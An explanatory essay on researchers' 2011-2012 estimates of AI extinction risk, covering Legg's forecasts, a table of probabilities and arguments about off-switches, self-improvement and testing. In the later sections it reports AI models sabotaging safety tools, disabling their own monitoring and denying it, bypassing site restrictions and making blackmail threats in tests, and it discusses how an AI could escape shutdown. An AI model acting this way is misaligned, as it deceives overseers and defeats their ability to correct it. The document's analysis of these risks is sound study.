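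The percentages later became the famous part of the answer. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, includes them in a collection of quotations called *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*. Its editors kept the question, the one-year limit, "I don't know" and the remark that nobody has a good estimate. They cut the opening caution about definitions and the contrast with a million years. The abridgement is reasonable because the cuts don't change what the percentages refer to.

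The other estimates quoted alongside Legg's are more likely to mislead. The same collection quotes Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind, who in 2023 was asked how likely she was to die from AI before 2100 and said "like 20 percent or something". Her figure covers most of a century and includes the chance that nobody builds dangerous AI, while Legg's covers one year and assumes that somebody has built it. They could therefore disagree even though her 20% falls within his range.

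The worst example is *Shane Legg*, an entry in Boys Who Cried AI, an online record of AI predictions. It lists 2018 as the year he predicted human-level AI would arrive, and marks the prediction closed and incorrect. But Legg gave human-level AI only a 10% chance of existing by 2018. The entry also attributes a statement about a "modal estimate" of 2025 to the interview, which doesn't contain it. Legg had said on his blog that 2025 was the most likely year.

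### How his timeline has fared

Legg formed his view of the date around 2001, after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He told Patel that he came to believe computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades. Algorithms that could use them would become more and more valuable, so people would probably find them. He also worked out that in the 2020s people should be able to train a model on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and he expected big things to start happening then. By 2023 he thought this had begun.

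This reasoning has held up well, but his more detailed expectations in 2009 were less accurate. He thought neuroscience would narrow the search for a design, and he listed several techniques, such as deep belief networks and slow feature analysis, that might eventually perform the functions of the brain's cortex. Powerful general models did follow, but most use a different design, the transformer, which Google researchers introduced for translation in 2017.

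The year 2028 appears in two of his forecasts with different meanings. In the interview it is the year by which he gave a 50% chance. On 31 December 2011 he wrote on his blog that he was leaving his prediction unchanged, as a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025, barring something like a nuclear war. A log-normal distribution has a long tail of late dates, which pulls the mean (the average) above the mode (the most likely year). Counting from 2011, the mean is 17 years and the mode 14, and the spread σ follows from

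mean / mode = exp(3σ²/2), so σ² = ⅔ · ln(17/14) ≈ 0.13 and σ ≈ 0.36.

That puts the 10%, 50% and 90% years at about 2021, 2027 and 2036. In the interview, Legg gave 2018, 2028 and 2050. The 50% years are close, but his interview answer allows for a much later arrival.

Legg still gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 when he spoke to Patel, and said he wouldn't be surprised if it took longer. In December 2025 he told Hannah Fry, the host of Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), that "minimal AGI" was probably about two years away, though it could be one or five. He defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do at least the cognitive tasks people typically can. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he expected full AGI, which would match the most exceptional human achievements,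 three to six years after minimal AGI.

Keeping the same date for so long is not the same as keeping the same opinion. Someone who held to the 2011 forecast would have lowered the chance for 2028 as the years passed without human-level AI. Spreading the forecast's 40 percentage points between 2018 and 2028 evenly puts 38% of the probability before the end of 2025. The chance of arrival by 2028, given none by then, would be

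(0.50 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38) ≈ 19%.

Legg was still at 50%. Either he had become much more confident about the pace of progress, or minimal AGI is an easier target than what he had in mind in 2011, or probably both. In the interview, he had called "human level" a vague term because a machine would be superhuman at some things and subhuman at others.

The forecast can't be settled yet. Legg told the Financial Times in September 2026 that it was premature to declare AGI achieved, as Ana Maria Constantin (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*. Even in 2029, a single outcome will be weak evidence of whether 50% was the right figure.

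In his December 2011 blog post, Legg made a prediction that is easier to check. He expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, by the end of 2019. It would have basic vision, sound processing, movement control and language, essentially all learnt rather than programmed, and would solve a range of simple problems, including new ones.

By the deadline, separate systems had learnt at least rudimentary versions of each ability, but nobody had combined them all in one. The nearest match was Gato, which came from Legg's own company, DeepMind, in 2022. This single network could caption images, hold a simple conversation, play video games and control a robot arm, but it did not process sound. Legg's prediction was therefore about three years early if Gato counts and somewhat more if it doesn't, though he was right about what kind of system would come.

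Legg told Kruel that human-level AI would be getting close when a machine could learn a very wide range of games from raw perception and transfer what it understood from one game to another. Gato played many games, but it learnt mostly by imitating programs that had already mastered them, so it only partly met the first half of this milestone.

### What he has said about the danger since

In 2023 Legg signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction, as did his colleague Lila Ibrahim (Fortune, 2026). The statement says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside "other societal-scale ...". It gives no probability, so someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both sign it. Liron Shapira, who hosts debates on AI risk, took one guest's support for it to mean only that the guest did not dismiss the risk as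 0.1% or lower.

Legg did tell TIME that year that there was a 70% chance that he and others would solve the alignment problem, making powerful AI behave as its makers intend, by 2028. Multiplying the remaining 30% by his 50% chance of AGI by the same year gives a 15% chance of AGI without a solution only if the two are independent, and Legg thinks they are linked. In his view, a machine needs good reasoning and a good understanding of the world to be reliably ethical, so some progress in ability is also progress in safety. AGI without a solution also would not necessarily kill everyone.

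By then he had a partial reply to his chicken-and-egg problem. He told Patel that trying to contain a very capable system was "probably not a winning strategy". Instead, its makers should have it reason step by step about the ethics of each option before acting, while people check the reasoning. Patel objected that a machine might understand human ethics perfectly and still pursue something else. Legg answered that the makers would have to specify the principles and keep checking that the machine followed them at least as consistently as a group of human experts would. This leaves open how the checkers would detect a machine whose visible reasoning was not its real reason for acting. Legg acknowledged the difficulty in the 2025 podcast, where he said that people must verify that the reasoning shows what the system is really trying to do.

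By the time he spoke to Fry, Legg no longer hoped for anything like the proof in Kruel's question, if he ever had. "You can't guarantee everything", he told her, comparing AI to surgery, which no honest surgeon would call completely safe. He wanted developers to test systems before release, monitor them afterwards and be ready to withdraw those that failed too often. That approach suits failures people can recover from, but it offers little protection against human extinction, because nobody would be left to withdraw the system.

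In the podcast, Legg also returned to his 2011 fear of an arms race, saying that global competition might make it impossible to stop the development of superintelligence. He gave this as a reason to work on making such a system ethical. When Patel asked whether DeepMind had sped up AI's capabilities, Legg said he thought it had, perhaps by a little, though much of the work would have happened before long anyway. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of the rival company Anthropic called for the industry to slow its releases of the most advanced models without pausing them. Constantin reports that Legg called the idea "worth considering" and said that capabilities must not advance faster than safety controls.

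## How to compare the other numerical answers

Nearly everyone else who gave a probability of extinction put it far below Legg's 5% to 50%. The figures still range from zero to 95%, partly because respondents counted different outcomes or considered different periods.

Of the 28 people whose interviews appeared on LessWrong, 18 rated the risk with a number, an upper limit or a word such as "low". The table lists these 18, with the numbers roughly in descending order and the verbal answers after them. It leaves out the eight people who appeared only on Kruel's own site. IIIM reported that two of these eight, Laird and Thórisson, saw limits to AI's potential to control everything, but that is not an estimate of extinction risk. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014), a summary by a group that studies AI forecasts, counts 37 interviewees, one more than the LessWrong index.

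"Badly done" and "self-modifying" in the fourth column are Kruel's wordings before and after he revised the question in January 2012.

| Respondent | Field | Answer | AI in the question | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loveland | Automated theorem proving | "Ultimately 95%" | Badly done | None |
| Legg | General AI | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Badly done | His own: about a year after human-level AI |
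| Gács | Theory of computation | "near 1%" | Self-modifying | 100 years, which he may not have seen |
| Rohrer | Robotics | "< 1%" | Badly done | None |
| Finin | Computer science | "0.001" | Badly done | None |
| Demski | General AI (doctoral student) | "let's say .001" | Badly done | None |
| Nilsson | AI, including planning and robotics | "0.01%" | Badly done | His own: the current century |
| Anderson | General AI (company founder) | "0.00%" | Self-modifying | 100 years, which she may not have seen |
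| Carrier | Ancient history | "< 10^-20" | Badly done | His own: infinite |
| Hayes | Logic-based AI | "Zero" | Badly done | None |
| Littman | Machine learning | "epsilon" | Badly done | None |
| Cohen | AI and language learning | "near zero" | Self-modifying | None |
| Franklin | Computer science | "tiny" | Badly done | None |
| Schmidhuber | Neural networks and general AI | "Low for the next few months" | Badly done | His own: a few months |
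| Levesque | Logic-based AI | "Low" | Badly done | None |
| Orseau | General AI | "pretty low" | Self-modifying | 100 years, which he may not have seen |
| Hall | Independent scientist and author | "unlikely but not inconceivable" | Self-modifying | None |
| Bentley | Computer science | "extremely unlikely" | Badly done | None |

Finin wrote 0.001 without a percent sign. Kruel had asked for a probability, so 0.001 most naturally means 0.1%, which is ten times Nilsson's 0.01%. Anyone who reads Finin's number as a percentage will wrongly rank his estimate below Nilsson's.

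### Whether replacement counts as extinction

Loveland gave the highest figure in the table and Carrier the lowest above zero, but Loveland's figure included the gradual replacement of humans by artificial life, which Carrier treated separately. Carrier thought it more than 90% likely, given any AGI at all, that people would eventually choose to turn themselves into something he called *Homo cyberneticus*. He put the chance of this at 10% by 2500, 50% by 3000 and 90% by 4000. On Loveland's definition, then, Carrier's answer would also be above 90%. Their answers can't be compared on Carrier's definition because Loveland gave no separate figure for machines killing everyone.

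Michael Dyer, who worked on language understanding, gave a 100% probability that humans would lose their dominance. He thought people would escape extinction only if their "robot masters" decided to keep some of them, but he didn't estimate how likely that was, so he is not in the table. Gács also thought humans might lose their leading role, but his 1% is for extinction alone.

### Carrier's estimate

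Carrier's figure of less than 10⁻²⁰ is for people dying out against their will. He reached it by dividing badly done AI into two types. Type (a) has more power than its makers intended and probably kills some people before they regain control. Type (b) has so much power that people cannot take it away. His estimates were:

P(extinction | type a) < 10⁻²⁰

P(extinction | type b) = 0.33 to 0.67

P(type b) < 10⁻²⁰

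A reader pointed out that the first estimate may follow from the definition, because Carrier had said of type (a) that "we will prevail". Carrier's answer therefore depends on the third estimate. He considered an uncontrollable AI very dangerous, but was almost certain that nobody would ever face one.

The problem with his answer of 10⁻²⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion, is how certain it is. If each of the seven billion people alive in 2011 had justifiably made one claim per second with that much confidence, it would have taken about 450 years, on average, for one of them to be wrong.

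Carrier's argument was that an AI needs power stations and servers, which people can shut down or bomb. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that this argument is mistaken, and a 1% risk of extinction if it is. That alone gives

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸,

a trillion times his limit. Several readers called the figure overconfident, and they were right. It is best read as a firm "no". Carrier is also a historian, so anyone who quotes it as the lowest estimate from an AI researcher has the wrong person. Nor was he hostile to the subject. He told Kruel that he followed and supported the Singularity Institute's work on it.

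### Zeros

Hayes answered "Zero" and called the whole idea ludicrous. Anderson's "0.00%" may also mean zero, though a reader suggested that she had rounded to two decimal places. If so, her probability could be anything below 0.005% (one in 20,000), which is half of Nilsson's figure.

A literal zero is a stronger claim than most people intend. In Bayesian reasoning, a person updates on new evidence by multiplying their odds by its strength, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the danger is real than if it isn't. Someone who starts at 0.005% has odds of 1 to 19,999. Evidence with a strength of 1,000 raises these to 1,000 to 19,999, a probability of about 5%. But no evidence can raise a probability of exactly zero, because zero times anything is zero.

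One reader observed that many people use zero as shorthand for a probability too small to bother with, and Hayes probably did the same rather than meaning that nothing could ever change his mind. His answer belongs at the bottom of any ranking, but including it in a geometric mean makes the mean zero, whatever everyone else said. Substituting a small number doesn't help much, because the choice of number largely determines the result. The geometric mean of Gács's 1% and a stand-in of 0.01% is 0.1%, but if the stand-in is Carrier's 10⁻²⁰, the mean is 10⁻¹¹.

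Littman's "epsilon" is the symbol mathematicians use for a positive quantity that can be as small as one likes, so his answer is above zero but doesn't specify a size. Cohen's "near zero" doesn't specify one either.

### Bounds and verbal answers

Rohrer's "< 1%" is an upper limit, so his actual estimate could have been almost the same as Gács's or Carrier's. Entering it as 1% in a calculation overstates his estimate by an unknown amount, and entering 0.5% would be a guess. He also answered "< 1%" when Kruel asked about rapid self-improvement, so he may have meant it as a general way of saying "very unlikely". He described his replies to Kruel as "wild-ass guesses".

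Words are harder to convert. Two respondents gave both words and numbers, and they used similar words for very different probabilities. Demski called some probabilities "somewhat low" and then entered them in a calculation as 10%. Carrier gave a chance of up to 1% that Apple's assistant Siri would become an AGI within ten years, and called this a "low probability". He used "very improbable" for something he put below 10⁻²⁰. Levesque's "Low" could therefore reasonably mean 10%, 1% or much less. He said that other causes of extinction, such as climate problems, were considerably more likely, but he gave no figures for those either.

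Some of the verbal answers also come with conditions that are easy to leave out when quoting them. Orseau expected the risk to be "pretty low" as long as people took it seriously, but thought it might be high if someone built a human-level AGI right away. Bentley's "extremely unlikely" refers to a self-aware AI taking over the world. He thought that if AI ever wiped people out, the most likely cause would be a stupid system that people relied on too much, and he gave no probability for that.

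It is safest to leave answers like "low" in words. A reader who needs numbers can try a range of values, say from 0.001% to 10%, and see whether the conclusion changes.

### Why 0.01% and 1% are far apart

In *Stan Franklin on risks from AI*, Franklin called the probability tiny but added that the loss would be so great that "the expectation is really difficult to estimate". The expectation is the probability multiplied by the size of the loss, so two probabilities that both sound small can give very different expectations. With seven billion people alive, a 1% risk of extinction amounts to 70 million expected deaths and a 0.01% risk to 700,000.

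That can reverse a decision. Suppose someone will certainly build the AI, and a $1 trillion safety programme would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth.

| Risk without the programme | Expected deaths prevented | Cost per death prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 million | About $143,000 |
| 0.01% | 70,000 | About $14.3 million |

A government willing to spend up to $10 million to prevent one death would pay for the programme at 1% and reject it at 0.01%. If it also counted the future generations who would never be born, the programme could be worth the money at either figure.

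This last step is risky because a large enough loss can justify acting on any probability, even a made-up one. It therefore matters whether there is a good reason for choosing 0.01% over, say, 0.0001%. None of the respondents had data to support so precise a figure.

Respondents who gave higher figures did not necessarily want more done about the risk. Nilsson, at 0.01%, wanted a little more work on safety immediately and "vastly" more as AGI came closer. Rohrer, whose upper limit was 1%, wanted no more money spent, and Finin, at 0.1%, did not think it important to make AI provably friendly first. A reader who admired Nilsson's reply remarked that some people would call 0.01% a small risk and "move right along".

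### Demski's multiplication

Demski was the only respondent to show how he calculated a probability of extinction from separate guesses. He described one route to extinction that required five things to be true of a human-level AI, and he gave each a probability.

| Condition | Demski's description | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| It is autonomous, with long-term goals | "somewhat low" | 0.1 |
| It is not socialised, so nobody's disapproval has shaped its behaviour | "somewhat low" | 0.1 |
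| It works out how to use spare computing power on the internet | "fairly high" | 0.9 |
| It has a goal that implies human extinction | "difficult to estimate" | 0.5 |
| It has no peers of similar ability | "somewhat low" | 0.1 |

Multiplying them gives

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.00045.

Demski's interview, as first published, had an extra factor of 0.1 between the 0.9 and the 0.5. This made the product 0.000045, which Demski rounded up to 0.0001 to allow for other routes to extinction. A reader spotted the mistake, and Demski asked Kruel to correct it. The corrected product is 0.00045, rounded up to 0.001, so his answer is 0.1%, the same as Finin's. Anyone who quotes 0.01% for Demski is using the uncorrected figure, which happens to match Nilsson's.

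Even the corrected calculation is unreliable, because multiplying plain probabilities is valid only if the conditions are independent. Otherwise, each factor has to be the probability of that condition given all the earlier ones. Demski's comments suggest some of his conditions are linked. He noted that an AI with many peers is more likely to be socialised, so an AI with none is less likely to be. If the chance that a solitary AI is unsocialised is 50% instead of 10%, the product rises fivefold to 0.00225.

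Small errors in the guesses also compound. Suppose that "somewhat low" could mean anything from 3% to 30%. Three of the factors have that description, so the result could be as low as

0.03³ × 0.9 × 0.5 ≈ 0.00001

or as high as

0.3³ × 0.9 × 0.5 ≈ 0.012,

a thousandfold range from about 0.001% to 1.2%. This is far wider than the uncertainty in any one guess.

The product also covers only one route. Demski called it the most plausible, but his rounding leaves just 0.00055 for every other way in which AI could cause extinction. He mentioned one himself. If the AI did have peers, the danger would come from most of them having goals that were bad for humans. Keep his first three factors, give the AI a 90% chance of having peers, and suppose there is a 5% chance that most of them have such goals. This second route then contributes

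0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0004,

nearly as much as the first.

Demski thought the deeper problem was that he had gone looking for reasons why the risk might be low. Each added condition makes the product smaller, so someone who keeps adding conditions can reach almost any figure. He wondered whether he had found so many because he wanted to, and he had a personal reason to want a low figure. A few years earlier, Yudkowsky had asked him on the phone whether he would publish the correct logic for an AI if he found it. Demski said yes, and Yudkowsky would not work with him. Demski then wrote out an estimate of the risk to convince himself that he was being rational, and it came out just low enough for him to continue AI research.

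The wish for reassurance is common. Many years later, Yoshua Bengio wrote in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry". Demski's list is still useful because a critic can dispute any line and see how much the total changes, which nobody can do with Finin's 0.001.

### Nilsson's two figures

Nilsson gave human-level AI a 90% chance of becoming superhuman within five years, but put the probability of extinction this century at 0.01%. A reader found these answers incongruous, especially since Nilsson also gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050.

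The two figures together limit how dangerous he can have thought a superhuman AI would be. Let S be the event that the AI becomes superhuman within five years, and E the event that it causes extinction this century. The total risk is at least as large as the part that comes through S:

P(S) × P(E | S) ≤ P(E)

0.9 × P(E | S) ≤ 0.0001

P(E | S) ≤ 0.00011

Nilsson's answers imply at most about a one-in-9,000 chance that a superhuman AI would kill everyone before the end of the century. This assumes that he answered the question as Kruel put it, on the condition that someone builds the AI. If he was giving an overall forecast instead, we also have to divide by his 90% chance of human-level AI by 2100, which raises the limit to 0.0001 / (0.9 × 0.9), or about one in 8,100.

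Someone can consistently believe that machines will soon surpass people and that those machines will almost certainly be harmless. The reader's complaint holds only if superhuman machines are likely to be dangerous, and the reader acknowledged that Nilsson might not expect intelligence alone to make an AI very powerful.

Another reader defended Nilsson, arguing that he was talking about jobs. Nilsson had said that his test of 80% of human jobs also applied to superhuman intelligence. The reader argued that a machine built to fill orders for paperclips has no reason to maximise the number of paperclips in the world. On this view, Nilsson was forecasting very good automation, which is less alarming than a general intelligence with its own plans.

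This defence is partly right. Nilsson stated his test explicitly, so it is unfair to read his 90% as a forecast of an all-powerful machine. But the reader also mistook Nilsson's 0.01% estimate of extinction for an estimate of an intelligence explosion. He gave a 50% chance that the AI would become superhuman within days. A machine that can do four-fifths of human jobs could probably do much programming, engineering and management, so it would not lack ability. For the risk to be as low as one in 9,000, its goals or people's control over it would have to be very reliable. For example, if there were a 1% chance that it acquired a goal incompatible with human survival, people would have to stop it about 99 times in 100.

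Nilsson didn't explain why he expected that much reliability. He may have assumed that the growing safety effort he recommended would succeed. In that case, his 0.01% would not be an answer to Kruel's question, which was about an AI that nobody had proved safe.

Finin gave a 1% chance of superhuman intelligence within five years and a 0.1% chance of extinction. If all of his extinction risk came through that 1%, his answers imply a 10% chance that an AI that improved so fast would kill everyone. That is 900 times the most that Nilsson's answers allow, although their figures for extinction differ only by a factor of ten.

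## How to judge the reasons behind the answers

Most respondents explained why they thought the danger was small or large. A reason can be good even if the probability given with it is a guess. Some of the reasons were also predictions about what AI systems would be like, and readers can now compare those predictions with real systems.

### Extinction, loss of control and replacement

Kruel asked about extinction, but several respondents were thinking of something else.

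| Outcome | What happens | Who discussed it |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Humans die out against their will | Hall, Gács |
| Loss of control | Humans survive but can't overrule machines | Dyer, Gács |
| Replacement | Artificial minds succeed humans, perhaps over centuries and by choice | Loveland, Carrier |

People could lose control of machines and go on living comfortably, as pets do. Or they could gradually turn themselves into something artificial, as Carrier expected, without losing control. So even a sound argument that machines won't want to kill people doesn't establish that people will stay in charge.

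The probability of extinction can be much lower than the probability of permanent disempowerment. AI Impacts' *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims* reports that an anonymous alignment researcher at a major AI lab sees a 25% chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 and an 85% chance that it permanently disempowers humanity. If extinction counts as a form of disempowerment, that leaves a 60% chance that people survive but never regain control. An answer about extinction alone would leave out most of what worries this researcher.

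Gács thought that if humans became irrelevant, nothing would have much reason to eradicate them. He knew that species die out every day without anyone intending it, but he assumed that at least some humans would find ways to survive for a few more centuries.

### Machines without ambitions

Hayes asked Kruel to imagine a superintelligent machine as an "unworldly boffin", a scientist who wants only to be left alone to think. He argued that a manufactured system has no feelings towards people, friendly or unfriendly. It would want power only if someone deliberately built in that desire, and as far as he knew nobody was doing so. A machine that only answers questions would also have no way to change much. He saw no inherent danger in such a device.

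Uther reached a similar view based on his colleagues' work. He wrote that most of them were building tools, meaning "artificial intelligence, not artificial self-motivation". He thought this was a good reason to want AI even if it never became smarter than people, because all of its intelligence would serve its owner's goals, while a human assistant has personal goals and needs persuading.

Readers replied that a machine doesn't need feelings to be dangerous. Like the program in Minsky's example, the boffin could think better with more computers, so it would have a reason to take resources from people. A machine with almost any final goal has some reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, because both help it reach that goal. These are called instrumental goals. Steve Omohundro had made this argument in his paper *The Basic AI Drives*, and one reader complained that of the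 four people in the second group post, only Nilsson seemed to know it.

Kruel called the paper tautological, arguing that anyone who assumes a machine will take every goal to its logical extreme has already assumed the danger.

Two readers of Hayes's interview argued about whether a goal has to be that extreme. One suggested that a machine built to keep a street corner at constant brightness might come to resent the sun. The other, an engineer, replied that nobody would design a street lamp that way. A sensible designer would have the machine maximise something like

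F(light) − G(resources used),

where F is flat across an acceptable band of brightness and G rises ever more steeply. Suppose the lamp already earns 99.9 of a possible 100 points from F by working normally. Seizing the power station could add at most 0.1, so the machine would reject the plan if it cost more than that.

A critic answered that the machine might buy its own generator so that its measured costs fell to zero, or build a copy of itself that ignored costs. The engineer replied that all of this should count as resources used. The engineer admitted that it would be hard to define "resources" in a way a machine could apply, but said an AI able to make such plans would probably have solved that problem already. If the engineer was right, a capable machine can have modest goals, but somebody has to design them carefully. Hayes, by contrast, thought that a machine would be harmless unless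 somebody deliberately made it ambitious.

Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* later restated Hayes's argument in terms of evolution. Animals evolved intelligence along with an instinct to survive, and in some species intelligence helped individuals dominate others. AI did not evolve, so its intelligence need not come with a drive to survive or dominate. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that intelligence alone makes a machine want to rule, but not to Hayes's readers, because resources are useful even to a machine with no instincts.

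Hayes's picture of a machine that only answers questions is out of date, because people now let AI agents send email and spend money through their accounts. Recent evidence also counts against his claim that ambition must be built in deliberately. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes an experiment that Anthropic published in November 2025. A model trained on real coding tasks began to hide its intentions and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained or told it to. Anthropic has also published case studies of models pursuing motives of their own against a user's instructions, for instance to protect another model. These cases fit poorly with Uther's description of an assistant that never argues.

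Another of Uther's predictions looks better. He expected AI's problems to be less like *The Terminator* than like "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", in which an enchanted broom keeps fetching water until the house floods. Anthropic reviewed a group of incidents in which its models had taken harmful actions during cybersecurity exercises, and found that the models had only ever been trying to solve the exercise. They had not tried to hide the evidence or work with other agents, and in some cases they had tried to stop.

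Uther found this type of problem less worrying because the machine isn't trying to hurt anyone. One reader liked the comparison but thought he had not considered how badly such a machine could go wrong. A machine that openly overdoes its task is usually easier to correct than one that deceives people. How much harm it does before people correct it depends on what they have put it in charge of.

### Switching the machine off

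Uther wrote that an off switch isn't hard to build and that in most cases it would be enough. If someone started a machine that set out to kill everyone, he expected the rest of the world to destroy it quickly. Anderson argued that every intelligence makes mistakes, because the world is complex and information is always incomplete. She concluded that people could sooner or later unplug any AI, even one designed to be unstoppable. She thought ten people with pitchforks and ten copies of the previous year's best AI could do it.

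The ten copies are the better part of Anderson's argument. People would have slightly older machines to help them deal with a new AI, which is reassuring if AI improves slowly, as she expected, and if the older machines can be trusted. Her point about mistakes is weaker. People make mistakes too, so a fallible machine can still beat them, and a mistake it makes "sooner or later" may come too late to help them.

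An off switch prevents a disaster only if people notice the problem, decide to act and then succeed:

P(stopped) = P(notice) × P(act | notice) × P(succeed | act)

If each of the three steps has a 90% chance of working, the chance that all three work is about 73%. To stop a dangerous machine 99 times in 100, people would need each step to work about 99.7% of the time.

Orseau gave reasons to doubt the last step. He thought an AGI could gain far more power than humanity without being more intelligent, because it could copy itself, restore itself from backups, send email in other people's names and trick its way into secure sites. But he also expected people to fight back, perhaps with electromagnetic pulses that disable electronics, and thought a machine that wanted to survive would often prefer a compromise.

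Dyer suggested the more practical test of whether people can still shut down a factory that makes robots. They can as long as they control its energy and materials, but not if the robots can build new factories and keep control of the supplies. Tromp, too, saw little risk while computers only assisted the people in control, and more risk as computers took over industrial, medical and economic processes.

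Recent incidents are most relevant to the first step, noticing the problem. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases from October in which agents treated routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI found out both times and says it is making its monitoring harder to disable.

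People can still cut such systems off. Anthropic ended live web access for its internal evaluations after Claude worked around restrictions on real websites, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. But Anthropic was restricting its own model, while Uther was counting on the whole world to act against somebody else's. According to openparliament.ca, Malo Bourgon of MIRI told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the world did not yet have an "off-switch" for AI development, by which he meant the ability to agree to stop advancing the most powerful AI and to enforce that agreement. He said it would require technical, institutional and legal capabilities.

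### Whether a machine can think itself smarter

Many of the more alarming scenarios involve an AI that improves itself very quickly. Littman did not believe that a machine could raise its intelligence by introspection alone. Tromp expected self-modification to require plenty of real-life interaction. Hall pointed out that much of science consists of running experiments and gathering data, and that more intelligence does little to speed up this work.

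Uther compared AI to a research lab. If a lab of 50 people is more intelligent than any one person, he asked, why hasn't it designed a smarter lab, which could then design a smarter one still? If the lab isn't more intelligent, perhaps AI will never be much more intelligent than a person either. He meant the question to make people think, and allowed that a "research lab singularity" might already be under way.

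Another of Hall's answers suggests why labs are a poor guide. He said that once someone has a human-level AI, they can make 20,000 copies and organise them like Google or Apple. A lab can't copy its best researcher, run her at ten times the speed or edit her brain. Labs may still be evidence that each extra researcher adds less than the last, which would slow an AI down as well.

Orseau asked how long it would take people to make a human brain vastly better if they could already run one on a computer, and he expected slow progress. He argued that if the brain's "software" were easy to improve, natural selection would probably have improved it by now. The remaining option was faster hardware, which he expected to improve at the pace of Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. But a human brain has to fit through the birth canal and run on about 20 watts. A machine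 in a data centre has neither limit, so evolution's failure to produce a better brain is weak evidence about what engineers could do.

Özkural presented both sides. He credited Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the theory of machine learning, with the first scientific account of runaway growth, in 1985. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers and then run on the faster machines themselves. They complete the next doubling in one year, the one after that in six months, and so on:

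2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Their speed would become infinite after four years if the laws of physics allowed it. Özkural then said that speed is not the same as intelligence. There are 2ⁿ possible programs of *n* bits, so a machine that searches through all of them needs twice as much computing power for each extra bit. A thousandfold increase in speed would let it search programs only about ten bits longer. He told Kruel to be skeptical of this argument, rightly, because good learning methods don't try every possibility.

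Korb thought the answer depended on how people built the first AGI. If they understood why their design worked, they could improve it and an intelligence explosion would follow. If they merely copied a brain in fine detail, then possibly nobody, not even the machine itself, would know how to improve it. Today's AI falls somewhere between the two, because developers know how to train better models but can't fully explain what a model has learnt.

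Other senior researchers did expect machines to improve themselves. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* quotes a newspaper report on David McAllester, whose work influenced the chess computer Deep Blue. He thought fully automated machines would inevitably design smarter versions of themselves, and he called this "incredibly dangerous".

The objection about introspection is strongest against a leap to superhuman ability within hours. It is weaker against growth over several years, because an AI could do experiments in that time. Coding agents already run the programs they write to see what fails. Slow growth doesn't guarantee safety either, since people might gradually hand over control. How fast an AI improves itself is also a separate question from whether it causes extinction. Levesque, for example, thought rapid self-improvement was likely but rated the risk of extinction as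 low.

### Teaching and testing instead of proof

Wang and Hall both thought it absurd to demand proof that an AI is safe before building it, as their comparisons with aeroplanes and babies show. Wang argued this more fully in *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (2012), a debate with Luke Muehlhauser, then director of the Singularity Institute.

Wang defined intelligence as the ability to adapt when knowledge and resources are insufficient. An adaptive system develops new goals from experience, and these can drift from or conflict with the goals its designers gave it. Its designers therefore can't settle its morals in advance and will have to educate it. Wang expected people to learn how to do this by working with "baby AGIs". He added that even an AI with perfect goals could do harm through ignorance in an unfamiliar situation.

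Muehlhauser accepted that a machine's intermediate goals would change, but thought an advanced AI would protect its final ones. A machine whose goal is to win at chess will win less often if that goal changes, so it has a reason to prevent the change. A machine with a bad final goal would then resist being educated out of it. Wang had already denied that a machine's initial goals would always dominate, and the two men ended the exchange still disagreeing about whether an intelligent machine has fixed final goals at all.

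One reader of the debate thought Wang had made a good case for not building AGI. The reader wrote that people are bad at educating children and that some children grow up to be awful. Another replied that the average child grows up to be an average person, not a James Bond villain. A third asked how dangerous an average person would be with superhuman power.

Orseau told Kruel a story about a man on a long walk in remote woods. A filthy stranger starts to follow and insult him, and won't stop. The man has a box in his pocket with a button that would make the stranger vanish, painlessly and without a trace. Orseau guessed that most people would say they wouldn't press it but would be highly tempted. He thought they would refuse more firmly if the man had a gun or a sword instead. He concluded that what people regard as moral may depend on how much power they have. If the same is true of AI,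 a weak machine's good behaviour is limited evidence of how it would behave once it was powerful.

This is a difficulty for Hall, who thought that standard quality assurance and testing could deal with AI. Even without it, tests can only show so much. If a system fails with probability *p* each time, it passes *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% gives

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

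for large *n*. After 1,000 tests without a failure, a tester can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. Even that assumes that the tests resemble real use.

Wang was right that experience would matter. Anthropic believes that Claude's blackmail threats in tests came originally from internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. The company says it has removed the behaviour from newer models, which suggests that re-education can work. But nobody meant to teach Claude to blackmail people. Developers train models on far more text than any person could read, so they know less about what a model is learning than parents usually know about what their child is learning.

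### Larger dangers

Levesque thought other causes of extinction were so much more likely than AI that anyone who survived them all would find AI comparatively easy to survive. Littman also ranked other dangers above AI, and Uther worried more about biology and global warming. Cohen expected people to wreck their universities through hostility to science and then wreck the planet.

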